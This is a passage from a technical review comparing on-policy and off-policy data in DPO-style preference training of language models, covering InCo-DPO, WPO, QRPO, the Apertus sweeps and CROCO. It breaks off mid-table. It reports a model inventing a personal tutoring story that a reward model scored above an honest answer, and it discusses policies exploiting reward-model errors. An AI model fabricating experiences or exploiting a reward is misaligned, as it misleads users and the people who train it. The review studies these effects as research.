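Llama's responses were off-policy for Zephyr, but in the first round they worked about as well as Zephyr's own, so distance from the policy cannot explain why UltraFeedback worked better. Sun and colleagues attribute its advantage to diversity, which they measure as the difference between the log-probabilities of the two responses in a pair. This measure also grows with differences in length and quality. UltraFeedback pairs responses from two different models, while the other two datasets pair two samples from one model, so clearer contrasts between good and bad answers may explain the result equally well.

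When the same experiment was run with the SLiC loss, the results agreed with the test in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, Llama's win rate was 28.9% after a round of training on UltraFeedback, then fell to 12.7% after a round on its own samples. DPO did not collapse on the same sequence. On-policy data can therefore work well with one loss and fail badly with another.

### Trading quality against shift

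The quality of a policy's own samples is limited by the policy, while other models can offer better responses but with a larger distribution shift. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured quality by the average score from the reward model ArmoRM, and shift by a consistency weight that is close to 1 for a policy's own samples.

Their first test used a Mistral 7B model from the Zephyr project that had received little training beyond supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt, they paired the best of five responses with the worst. Pairs from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much stronger model, gave a clearly higher win rate than the policy's own pairs. This agrees with the first-round result for Zephyr, although this test used a different outside model, a different labeller and more samples per prompt.

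The order reversed for two models with more thorough post-training. Wang and colleagues' method, InCo-DPO, takes the first two to eight tokens of a response from the stronger model and has the policy generate the rest. It did better than either source alone.

| Model and data | Reward | Consistency weight | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, off-policy | 0.151 | 0.60 | 46.9% | 35.1% |
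| Llama-3-8B, on-policy | 0.144 | 1.01 | 48.1% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, InCo-DPO | 0.146 | 0.89 | 50.6% | 37.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, off-policy | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8% | 54.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, on-policy | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, InCo-DPO | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9% | 60.8% |

(Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult prompts with a GPT-4 judge.)

For Gemma, borrowing a few tokens from the outside responses gained three quarters of their reward advantage and hardly changed the consistency weight. Part of the improvement may come from tuning, since Wang and colleagues tried four learning rates for InCo-DPO but took the on-policy baseline's settings from Meng and colleagues. InCo-DPO also sampled at a lower temperature, but at the baseline's temperature of 0.8 it still reached 70.6% on AlpacaEval 2.

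One of their examples raises a doubt about the reward, because ArmoRM scored a false answer higher than a true one. When a prompt asked for an event in which the model had helped someone, Gemma answered that a language model has no personal experiences, and ArmoRM gave this a score of 0.08. Starting the answer with "A few years ago" led Gemma to invent a story about tutoring a girl named Sarah, which scored 0.23.

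Wang and colleagues also tried pairs in which the chosen response always came from the stronger model and the rejected one from the policy. They dropped pairs in which the stronger model's response had the lower reward, but training on the rest still did worse than training on purely on-policy data, so raising the quality of the chosen response was evidently not enough.

### The quality of the chosen response

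Pan and colleagues varied the quality of each side of a pair separately. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly documented fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, on prompts that each had five responses, which a reward model had ranked from best to worst. On UltraFeedback, these were the length-controlled win rates:

| Quality of the response that varies | Chosen varies, rejected is the worst | Rejected varies, chosen is the best |
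|---|---|---|
| Worst | – | 36.5% |
| Low | 25.8% | 34.5% |
| Medium | 26.7% | 34.2% |
| High | 30.9% | 33.6% |
| Best | 36.5% | – |

Changing the chosen response moved the result by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one moved it by 2.9. A better chosen response also widens the quality gap within the pair, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Using better chosen responses while keeping the gap similar added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the same chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

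They then replaced the off-policy pairs for 10% of the prompts. For each of these prompts, the starting model wrote eight responses, and the best was paired with the dataset's chosen response. The higher-scoring of the two became the new chosen response. With good off-policy data, this raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, while replacing 20% gave 39.2%. With weaker data, the win rate rose from 25.8% to 27.7% with 10% replaced and to 27.4% with 20%. A small share of on-policy data thus helped most when the rest was already good. But the replacement rule can only maintain or improve the quality of the chosen responses, so some of the gain may come from better responses rather than from their being on-policy.

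The results are averages of three runs with different seeds, but Pan and colleagues do not report the spread across runs. They used one learning rate and one beta for all DPO runs.

### Learning from two weaker models

Although the chosen response is important, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that outside data need not come from a stronger model. They used the same starting model as Pan and colleagues, and took every chosen response from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and every rejected one from the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family. They assumed that the larger model's answer was better instead of having a judge label the pairs. GPT-4o's labels matched this assumption 80.5% of the time.

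| Model or preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, writer of the chosen responses | 57.5 | 17.8 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT before DPO | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| DPO on Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| DPO on Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| DPO on the original Tülu 3 preference data | 63.0 | 32.8 |

The original Tülu 3 data used responses from models with around 70 billion parameters and labels from GPT-4o. The small-model pairs matched this data, and the model trained on them was clearly better than the model that wrote their chosen responses. Even pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B models helped, although the better of these two models scored 11.4 points below the starting model.

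Supervised fine-tuning on weak responses can lower a model's performance. In a separate test on UltraFeedback pairs from older models, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the chosen responses cut its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

A formula that Pan and colleagues derive shows how this is possible. If the chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

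$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Only the ratio of the two distributions matters. Suppose responses come in three grades, and the reference model writes excellent ones more often than either outside model:

| | Excellent | Good | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| Chosen responses | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
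| Rejected responses | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| DPO optimum at beta 1 | 0.563 | 0.352 | 0.085 |
| DPO optimum at beta 0.5 | 0.697 | 0.272 | 0.031 |

Fine-tuning on the chosen responses would pull the share of excellent answers down towards 0.2. DPO raises that share because excellent answers are twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues say it is unreasonable to expect a policy to be much better than the chosen responses it was trained on, but under their own formula it can be.

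The same mechanism can change a model too much. In a controlled test, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to prefer answers with three bold section headings to answers with two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings to 81.1, with almost every word turned into a heading. Such pairs show which way to change the model but not how far, so beta, the learning rate and the length of training have to limit the change. Geng and colleagues also prove, for a simple classifier, that labels from two weak teachers can improve a stronger student because the teachers' errors are mostly unrelated to the student's. The proof likewise sets how long to train at a given learning rate, since a student that trains for too long also learns the teachers' errors.

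Geng and colleagues also varied the quality gap, using all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point quality scale, then levelled off. Two datasets left the model worse than before DPO, and both paired the 72B model with one of similar quality, the 32B or the 14B. The log-probabilities of both responses fell during these runs. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was making the policy less likely to write either kind of answer, even though both were better than its own. The failure also fits the finding by Razin and colleagues that similar responses cause likelihood displacement.

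Geng and colleagues found little benefit from improving the chosen responses once they were as good as the policy's own, which seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' results. But below that level, quality mattered in both studies. Many of UltraFeedback's responses are weaker than Tülu-3-8B-SFT's, so much of the improvement that Pan and colleagues measured may have occurred in that range. Geng and colleagues also used a broad average, while Pan and colleagues found their largest effects on AlpacaEval 2.

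Data from outside models can therefore work well even when those models are no better than the policy, as long as the chosen responses are not much worse than the policy's own and are clearly better than the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues did not train on pairs made entirely of the policy's own samples, so their results don't show that outside pairs are better than on-policy ones.

### The data source as one more setting

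Matrenok and colleagues searched over data sources in the same way as over learning rates. Their method, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), fits the policy to the reward of each single response, expressed as a rank among the reference model's own responses. They compared it with DPO, SimPO and REBEL in six data settings. Training began either from the initial model or after an epoch of fine-tuning on the chosen responses. From each starting point, they used one of three kinds of pair:

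- the dataset's own responses;
- the best and worst of six responses from the starting model;
- two random responses from the starting model.

Each method had 54 runs for every combination of model and dataset, with three learning rates and three betas. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates. DPO's result comes from whichever of its 54 runs scored best on a separate reward-based validation.

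| Model and dataset | Initial model | After fine-tuning on chosen responses | Best DPO model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, Magpie-Air | 18.1% | 23.0% | 47.7% |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, UltraFeedback | 18.1% | 9.8% | 39.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Magpie-Air | 27.6% | 25.3% | 42.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 27.2% | 13.4% | 38.8% |

Most of the four methods did best with the dataset's responses on Magpie-Air, where those responses came from a stronger model, and with self-generated responses on UltraFeedback, where the dataset's were weaker than the initial models' own. The boundary test would probably have led to the same choices. Pairing also mattered, as DPO did better in several cases with two random samples than with the best and worst of six.

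The ranking of data sources also depended on beta. When Matrenok and colleagues trained the Tülu model on Magpie-Air prompts with QRPO, self-generated responses gave better results at a beta of 0.1, but the stronger model's responses at 0.003 gave the best results overall. The researchers say that papers often report their best scores from this loosely regularized regime, where high variance and a hyperparameter search can produce a very good run. They do not expect the regime to be stable in large training pipelines. If they are right, comparing best scores makes outside data look better than it would in a typical run.

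### Fine-tuning on the chosen responses first

An epoch of fine-tuning on the chosen responses moves the policy towards the data, so DPO starts with a smaller distribution shift. The effect on win rate depends on the quality of the responses. In Matrenok and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning raised the Tülu model's win rate by 4.9 points on Magpie-Air but roughly halved both models' win rates on UltraFeedback. When fine-tuning lowers the win rate, DPO has to recover the loss before it can improve on the initial model.

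The main results don't show whether this step makes DPO less sensitive, because they give only the best model for each method. A direct test would compare the spread of results across the nine learning-rate and beta settings with and without fine-tuning. The error bars on the reward scores don't measure variation between training seeds either. They come from evaluating the same trained model three times, because repeating the training would have taken too many resources.

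### Weighting pairs by their likelihood

WPO (weighted preference optimization), which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024, leaves the responses unchanged and gives less weight to those the policy would rarely write. It multiplies the DPO loss by the consistency weight that Wang and colleagues also use to measure shift:

$$w(x,y)=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\frac{p_t}{s_t}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

Here $p_t$ is the policy's probability for token $t$ of the response, and $s_t$ is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the tokens it could write at that point. This sum equals the average probability of a token that the policy samples there. If the next-token probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then $s_t$ is 0.38, so the ratio $p_t/s_t$ is 1.32 for the most likely token and 0.53 for the least likely. Unlike a full density ratio, the geometric mean of these ratios doesn't grow extremely large as responses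 get longer, but it no longer corrects exactly for the difference between the two distributions.

In principle, this weighting should make training steadier. If a response's average per-token log-probability falls by 3.3 during training, its weight falls by a factor of about 27, other things being equal. Plain DPO with a low beta could keep making almost equally large updates on the same pair. However, a weight that is equally low for every pair would change little, because the Adam optimizer largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient.

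Wang and colleagues tested WPO on their own InCo-DPO data and on hybrid data, in which one of five candidate responses came from the stronger model.

| Method and data | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval 2 | Gemma-2-9B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.6% | 21.2% | 47.9% | 41.1% |
| DPO, on-policy data | 48.1% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 56.8% |
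| WPO, hybrid data | 36.1% | 16.4% | 72.3% | 59.8% |
| DPO, InCo-DPO data | 50.6% | 37.9% | 71.9% | 60.8% |
| WPO, InCo-DPO data | 37.4% | 26.7% | 73.1% | 63.7% |

WPO improved on DPO for Gemma but did much worse for Llama, where the hybrid version scored below the starting model on Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues suspect that Llama was forgetting earlier abilities. The comparison on InCo-DPO data is cleaner because only the method and its settings changed.

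WPO helped Gemma most when the data was further from the policy. Wang and colleagues had Gemma rewrite the stronger model's answers in its own words, which gave responses with a consistency weight of only 0.68. On these responses, WPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 68.4% to 75.7%. On the InCo-DPO data, which was closer to the policy, it raised the win rate from 71.9% to 73.1%. This supports the idea that weighting reduces the harm from distribution shift, at least for one model.

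This evidence still concerns only the average result. Wang and colleagues report neither repeated training seeds nor the spread across learning rates, and WPO made the outcome less predictable between the two models. InCo-DPO's results hint at another kind of steadiness, since the choice of outside model mattered far less when that model supplied only the first few tokens. Training Gemma on responses from three different outside models gave AlpacaEval 2 win rates ranging from 57.2% to 65.9%, while InCo-DPO with the same three models gave 70.1% to 71.9%.

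## Whether on-policy data narrows the spread across settings and seeds

Most comparisons of data sources report an average or a best score. If on-policy data also made training steadier, a team would lose less by picking a poor learning rate or drawing an unlucky seed. Testing this takes a grid of runs for each data source, which few teams have published. Apertus, a Swiss project that builds fully open language models, is one of the few to have published sweeps of both offline and online training.

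### Offline and online sweeps at 8 billion parameters

Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* how they chose the DPO settings for the Apertus 1.5 models. To build their offline pairs, they had 24 other models, with 0.5 to 675 billion parameters, answer every prompt. A judge model scored the answers, and they paired the best answer to each prompt with the worst. One of their sweeps used length-normalized DPO, in which a beta of 25 has the same effect on a 250-token response as a beta of 0.1 in ordinary DPO.

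The table gives average scores across 16 benchmarks, and the starting model averaged 47.8. "No gain" means Xu and colleagues report only that the run did not improve on that average.

| Beta | Learning rate $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-7}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48.0 | 49.4 | No gain | No gain |
| 2.5 | 47.8 | 51.1 | No gain | No gain |
| 5 | No gain | 51.9 | 50.4 | No gain |
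| 25 | 47.8 | 51.4 | 52.9 | 53.4 |
| 50 | – | 50.4 | 51.7 | 52.2 |
| 100 | – | 49.3 | 50.4 | 51.0 |

The original grid had 16 settings, with betas from 0.5 to 25. The last two rows were added later. The ten best of the 16 settings had averages between 47.8 and 53.4, so the full spread is at least 5.6 points. Five of the six failures used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ or more with a beta of 5 or less.

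The averages also obscure large drops on individual benchmarks. The run with a beta of 5 and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ averaged 50.4, but its score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, fell from 54.1 to 32.5. The same run had the highest AlpacaEval score of the ten, so a team that tested only chat would have chosen it.

Xu and colleagues fixed beta at 0.1 for online DPO and tried three learning rates. They also tried three learning rates for online DPO after a round of offline DPO. The starting model for these runs averaged 51.7, and a single offline run from the same checkpoint reached 55.4.

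| Learning rate | Online DPO | Offline DPO, then online |
|---|---|---|
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | – | 55.7 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 55.0 | 56.4 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 56.1 | 57.1 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 54.9 | – |

The online averages differed by only 1.2 points over a tenfold range of learning rates, while the offline spread was at least 5.6 points. This is only suggestive evidence that on-policy data makes training steadier, because the offline sweep started from an Apertus 1.0 model and the online sweep from an intermediate Apertus 1.5 checkpoint. Xu and colleagues also warn that scores are comparable only within a table because the evaluations changed.

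The offline grid was also much wider, covering a fiftyfold range of betas and a hundredfold range of learning rates. At a beta of 25, the offline spread was 2.0 points across learning rates from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$. In a separate check on an intermediate Apertus 1.5 checkpoint, raising the offline learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ changed the averages by at most 0.1 points. With a well-chosen beta, offline training was not clearly more sensitive to the learning rate than online training.

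A bug weakens the comparison further. During the online sweep, the software sampled responses from the initial policy instead of the current one. These responses were self-generated but became less on-policy as training went on, so the sweep is not evidence that sampling from the current policy has a steadying effect. Xu and colleagues later fixed the bug and kept the learning rate selected in the sweep.

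Some abilities declined even where average scores stayed flat. All three online runs lost 7.9 to 12.8 points on DROP, a reading test, and 5.9 to 8.8 points on HumanEval, a coding test. The offline run from the same checkpoint lost 0.4 points on DROP and gained 0.7 on HumanEval.

The best settings for ordinary DPO scored about the same on offline data. In a grid of 60 settings, the ten best had average scores between 51.4 and 51.9 and included all three batch sizes. In the length-normalized grid, only two of the 16 settings came within a point of the best, although the best score was about 1.5 points higher than ordinary DPO's. Xu and colleagues don't give the scores of the other 50 ordinary runs, so little can be inferred about the full spread.

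### The same online setting at 70 billion parameters

The best online setting for the 8B model did not carry over to a larger one. Xu and colleagues applied it to the supervised fine-tuned Apertus 1.0 70B model and compared it with two more cautious settings:

| | Starting model | Rate $5\times10^{-6}$, beta 0.1 | Rate $2\times10^{-6}$, beta 0.25 | Rate $2\times10^{-6}$, beta 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
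| Overall average | 46.3 | 47.6 | 49.1 | 48.9 |
| Coding | 60.5 | 44.3 | 60.0 | 61.0 |
| Mathematics | 27.2 | 20.7 | 28.7 | 29.3 |
| Instruction following | 68.9 | 79.7 | 76.8 | 75.7 |
| Average response length in tokens | 280 | 160 | 246 | 253 |

With the 8B setting, coding performance fell by 16.2 points and responses became much shorter, although instruction following improved more than with either alternative. Lowering the learning rate and raising beta together avoided the damage, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered.

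The starting checkpoint mattered too. When Xu and colleagues used the 8B setting on the Apertus 1.5 70B model, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, the coding score barely changed, from 74.1 to 74.5. Offline DPO from that checkpoint had a slightly higher overall average than online DPO (56.1 against 55.5), but 10.6% of its outputs were degenerate, against 2.2% for online DPO. For the released 70B model, they ran offline DPO, then online DPO at half the 8B learning rate.

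Mahadik and colleagues found that, with offline pairs, settings that work well at one model size often fail at another. The Apertus result shows that fresh samples do not remove this problem.

### Self-generated pairs, fixed or resampled

Another experiment keeps the settings constant and varies where the responses come from. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained two multilingual models, EuroLLM-9B and the 3-billion-parameter aya-3B, on pairs of their own responses. They translated 20,000 English prompts into six other European languages. Each model wrote 64 responses to every prompt in every language, and a reward model trained on English preferences scored them. The chosen response had the highest score. The rejected response had the score closest to two standard deviations below the average for that prompt, a rule meant to give a clear but not extreme contrast.

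DPO on these fixed pairs produced modest gains and little harm. Across seven languages, with training on each language alone or on all of them together, EuroLLM-9B improved on standard benchmarks in 10 of 14 cases and never lost more than 1.3 points. For aya-3B, every change was between −0.5 and +0.6 points. (The paper's text reports 11 gains for aya-3B, but the table shows seven.) The gains were clearer in open-ended writing. With one judge model, the versions trained on all languages beat their starting models in every language, with length-controlled win rates of 53.8% to 58.4% for EuroLLM-9B and 55.5% to 66.3% for aya-3B. With a second judge, this held for EuroLLM-9B, but aya-3B's win rate was below 50% in Danish and English.

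Self-generated data did not prevent score drops under every training method. Supervised fine-tuning of aya-3B on its own highest-scoring responses lowered its benchmark scores in every language, by 3.0 to 10.6 points. But this training used a learning rate 40 times as high as DPO's, so the loss function may not explain the difference between the two methods.

To test off-policy data, Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM-9B on the pairs that aya-3B had written. These were the changes from EuroLLM-9B's starting scores after training on all seven languages together:

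| Language | EuroLLM-9B's own pairs | aya-3B's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| German | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| English | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| French | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Italian | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Average | +0.4 | +0.2 |

The model's own pairs did better in five of the seven languages, but the average advantage was only about 0.2 points. Results varied across languages by 2.5 points with the model's own pairs and 2.4 points with the other model's pairs, so self-generated data did not make the gains more uniform.

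Zhang and colleagues conclude that the source of the data matters, not its quality. The experiment can't separate source from quality, because aya-3B is a smaller model whose responses got lower reward scores. They also sampled aya-3B at a temperature of 0.1 and EuroLLM-9B at 0.7, which probably made aya-3B's 64 responses more alike and weakened the contrast within its pairs.

In the last comparison, fixed pairs worked better than continually resampled on-policy data. On the Danish benchmarks, EuroLLM-9B gained about 0.6 points by step 200 with fixed pairs, then held that level. With fresh samples throughout training, it stayed within 0.2 points of its starting score, and Zhang and colleagues describe these results as substantially more variable. They are referring to variation in scores during training and don't mention repeating the runs with new seeds.

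To save compute, the online run also sampled only 16 responses per prompt instead of 64. If rewards are roughly normally distributed, the best of 64 lies about 2.3 standard deviations above the average and the best of 16 about 1.8, so the online run had weaker chosen responses. Zhang and colleagues call the result suggestive, since it covers only one language and one online method.

### Feedback loops with a reward model

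Zhang and colleagues blame the weak online result on a feedback loop between the policy and the reward model. For example, if the reward model slightly overrates answers with bullet points, the error affects the labels on fixed pairs once, on responses from the starting model. With resampling, the first updates make bullet points more common. The next samples then include answers with even more of them, the reward model scores those higher, and the policy moves further in the same direction.

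The formula for the best policy weights responses exponentially, so the effect can be large. If the reward model overrates a response by 0.5, the response's relative odds are about 148 times too high at a beta of 0.1. The formula doesn't depend on where the training responses came from. On-policy training may simply get closer to this optimum, and so reproduce the reward model's errors more fully.

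Fixed pairs give only partial protection. Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer three section headings to two, without any resampling, and it ended up writing 81 headings on average.

The experiment also leaves it unclear whether a loop occurred. If it did, the reward model's scores should have kept rising while the benchmark scores stalled. A policy that stays within 0.2 points of its starting score may instead have changed very little. Zhang and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues' proof that online DPO reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. That proof assumes that the chosen responses stay fixed while the policy generates new rejected ones, but in this experiment the policy generated both.

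Resampling responses during training can create a feedback loop even when the reward contains no errors. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a single prompt that asked for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format. A rule gave every answer in the right format a reward of 1 and all others 0. Before training, the model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. DPO reduced the variety of its answers, and online DPO reduced it more than offline DPO. As the model's answers became more alike, so did the responses in the next training batch.

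In the same experiment, however, the reward was steadier during online training than offline. Lanchantin and colleagues suspect that, with only one prompt, the model trained offline had quickly learned all it could. A model that almost always gives the same valid answer will also have a very steady reward, so the reward can be steady even when the model's answers have become less varied.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, asked whether cautious offline training protects a model from exploiting a reward model later. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback at betas of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. Each version then trained online on school mathematics problems, with rewards from three small reward models, while the researchers tracked the share of correct answers separately. Their measure of damage starts from the gap between the two, each divided by the size of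 its starting value:

$$G(t)=\frac{r_{\text{proxy}}(t)}{|r_{\text{proxy}}(0)|}-\frac{r_{\text{true}}(t)}{|r_{\text{true}}(0)|}$$

Here $r_{\text{proxy}}$ is the average score from the reward models and $r_{\text{true}}$ is the accuracy at step $t$. (The original formula adds a tiny constant to each denominator.) The damage is the area under this curve wherever it is positive. It was 31.1 at the lowest beta, 43.0 at the middle and 145.8 at the highest, so the most cautious offline training led to the most damage.

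If this held up, an offline setting could still affect the outcome after a model switches to its own fresh samples. But the online stage penalized the model for straying from the offline model, and the strength of that penalty also grew with beta, so the three runs differed in both stages. Sahoo and colleagues call the relation statistically significant, but they report no repeats with other seeds, and three results fall into increasing order by chance one time in six.

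The measure is also fragile. If the average score from the reward models starts near zero, dividing by it produces enormous values, which may be why the gap in the low-beta run swung to about −3 million. Negative gaps don't count towards the damage, so the run with by far the most volatile curve received the lowest damage score.

Their explanation is that a high beta makes the policy's responses less varied, which gives the online stage a narrow region where the reward models disagree and the policy can exploit them. The measurements offer little support for the claim that a high beta reduces variety, since the three offline models had almost the same entropy, a measure of how varied their outputs are, at 0.81 to 0.82. The derivation in the appendix also shows the opposite, with entropy rising with beta. All three betas were far above the 0.01 to 0.1 common in DPO experiments, so the offline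 models may not have differed much.

### DPO and GRPO in an audio task

The evidence for on-policy sampling looks stronger in a task with very short answers. Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models to adjust a loudspeaker's sound. The model receives a request such as "make it warmer" and must answer with two numbers between −6 and 6, in a strict format. About 90,000 listener judgements supplied the reward for every pair of numbers.

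Models trained with DPO and GRPO at four values of beta were tested on a kind of request absent from training. Each cell below gives the average reward, followed by the share of answers in the right format. The best possible answer gets a reward of 1, and a malformed answer gets 0.

| Beta | 0.5B, GRPO | 0.5B, DPO | 1.5B, GRPO | 1.5B, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44, 100% | 0.00, 0% | 0.52, 100% | 0.00, 0% |
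| 0.1 | 0.49, 100% | 0.31, 47% | 0.53, 100% | 0.00, 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.52, 100% | 0.33, 81% | 0.53, 100% | 0.32, 69% |
| 1 | 0.50, 94% | 0.30, 98% | 0.51, 100% | 0.07, 10% |

GRPO's rewards varied by 0.08 for the smaller model and 0.02 for the larger one, while DPO's varied by 0.33 and 0.32. Much of this contrast depends on the results at beta 0, which are hard to interpret. Stylianou and colleagues give the standard DPO loss, which equals $\log 2$ for every pair when beta is 0. Its gradient is then zero, so training cannot change the model. Unless they used a modified loss, the 0% in the DPO columns describes untrained models given the short prompt used in training, and not a collapse caused by DPO. (With a much more detailed prompt, the untrained models got the format right 54% and 100% of the time.)

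Without that row, the spread in reward on the smaller model is 0.03 for both DPO and GRPO, though DPO's format rate still varies far more. On the larger model, DPO remains much less predictable. Its format rate rose from 0% to 69% and then fell to 10% as beta increased. A higher beta should hold the model closer to its starting point, so the drop at beta 1 may be partly chance.

The comparison also changed much more than the freshness of the responses:

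- GRPO gave every malformed answer a reward of −1 throughout training. DPO could learn from malformed answers only if they were among the fixed rejected responses.
- DPO's pairs came from the starting model, with the best-rated settings added to the chosen responses where the model had not found them. The data was therefore mostly stale, not foreign.
- GRPO used twice DPO's learning rate and about five times as many responses per update.
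- Beta sets the strength of a separate penalty in GRPO, while in DPO it also scales the margin between the two responses.

The experiment suggests that a model learns a strict format more reliably when training penalizes its current mistakes, but it doesn't show that on-policy preference pairs would make DPO itself less sensitive to beta.

A second experiment in the same work, which ran DPO after GRPO, bears on that question more directly. The pairs came from the model that GRPO had just trained, again with the best-rated settings added, so they were mostly self-generated and close to the policy at the start of DPO. The researchers varied how many answers GRPO sampled per prompt and recorded the larger model's reward before and after DPO:

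| Answers per prompt in GRPO | After GRPO | After GRPO and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 32 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Five nearly equal starting points led to very different results, even though each model trained on pairs drawn mainly from its own responses. To check whether this was chance, Stylianou and colleagues repeated the best setting with four new seeds and got rewards of 0.60, 0.58, 0.56 and 0.58, a standard deviation of 0.016. With only four runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be as high as 0.06, which is still less than half the 0.13 across the five settings. The setting therefore seems to have mattered much more than the seed, but they repeated only the best setting, and the poor ones may vary more across seeds.

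### The missing crossed experiment

Only an experiment that varies the data source, settings and seeds together can separate their effects. No published study of preference training in language models appears to have done this.

The work on QRPO by Matrenok and colleagues comes closest to testing whether on-policy data narrows the spread across settings and seeds. They trained on each data source with different learning rates and betas, but they did not repeat the training with new seeds, and their main results don't show the spread for each data source.

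Other studies address only part of the question. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports means and variances over several seeds, across models, datasets and judges, but it compares ways of selecting pairs within online DPO. Sun and colleagues varied the data source but used a single learning rate and beta. Kim and colleagues, who saw steady gains over successive on-policy rounds, also used one setting per task.

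A toy experiment in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) comes closer to the full design. Cha and Cho replaced the language model with a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and rewarded samples from one rare cluster. They ran 20 seeds and varied beta and the number of training iterations. Some runs started from a wide reference model that covered six of the eight true clusters, and the others from a narrow one that covered three or four and rarely produced samples near the target.

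In a comparison of on-policy and off-policy DPO, off-policy data reduced the variance across runs that started from the narrow model but increased it across runs that started from the wide one.

Cha and Cho describe a "sampling trap" that may explain the effect on the narrow model. A policy that hardly ever produces the desired behaviour can't collect examples of it, so which runs escape depends on chance. If a good response has a probability of 0.001, about 37% of runs will not have produced it after 1,000 samples. The rest will have at least one example to learn from, so two seeds can give very different results. A fixed dataset that contains the response gives every run the same chance to learn it.

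The same reasoning could apply to language models whose best responses are unlikely at the start. Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh sampling raised the average reward most in those cases. Fresh sampling could also make the result depend more on the seed in those cases, but they did not test this.

A direct test could be done with 90 runs, using two data sources, nine settings and five seeds for each combination. At a single setting, the standard deviations for the two data sources would have to differ by a factor of about 3.1 to be significantly different at the 5% level. Pooling the seeds from all nine settings lowers this factor to about 1.4, provided that scores are normally distributed and the noise is similar at every setting. If each run took about 100 GPU-hours, like the 4-billion-parameter runs by Mahadik and colleagues, training would take around 9,000 GPU-hours. Sampling and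 labelling new responses would add to this total.

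## How often responses must be refreshed

If distribution shift makes training unstable, older responses should do more harm, and slightly old ones should be tolerable. Tang and colleagues found that mildly shuffling the online data did no visible harm, and the two-round training by Sun and colleagues sometimes worked well even though it kept the same responses for about 478 updates. To find out how old responses can be before they harm training, a team has to vary how often the policy generates new ones and hold everything else fixed.

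### Semi-online DPO

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained one with DPO on responses generated by the other, and updated the generator to the latest weights every $s$ training updates.Varying $s$ gives online DPO at $s=1$, semi-online DPO at 5, 10 and 100, and offline DPO if the generator is never updated. For comparison, they ran GRPO, always on fresh samples.

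One task was mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Each pair consisted of a random correct solution and a random wrong one, and training skipped any problem whose sampled solutions were all correct or all wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three test sets.

| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
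| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
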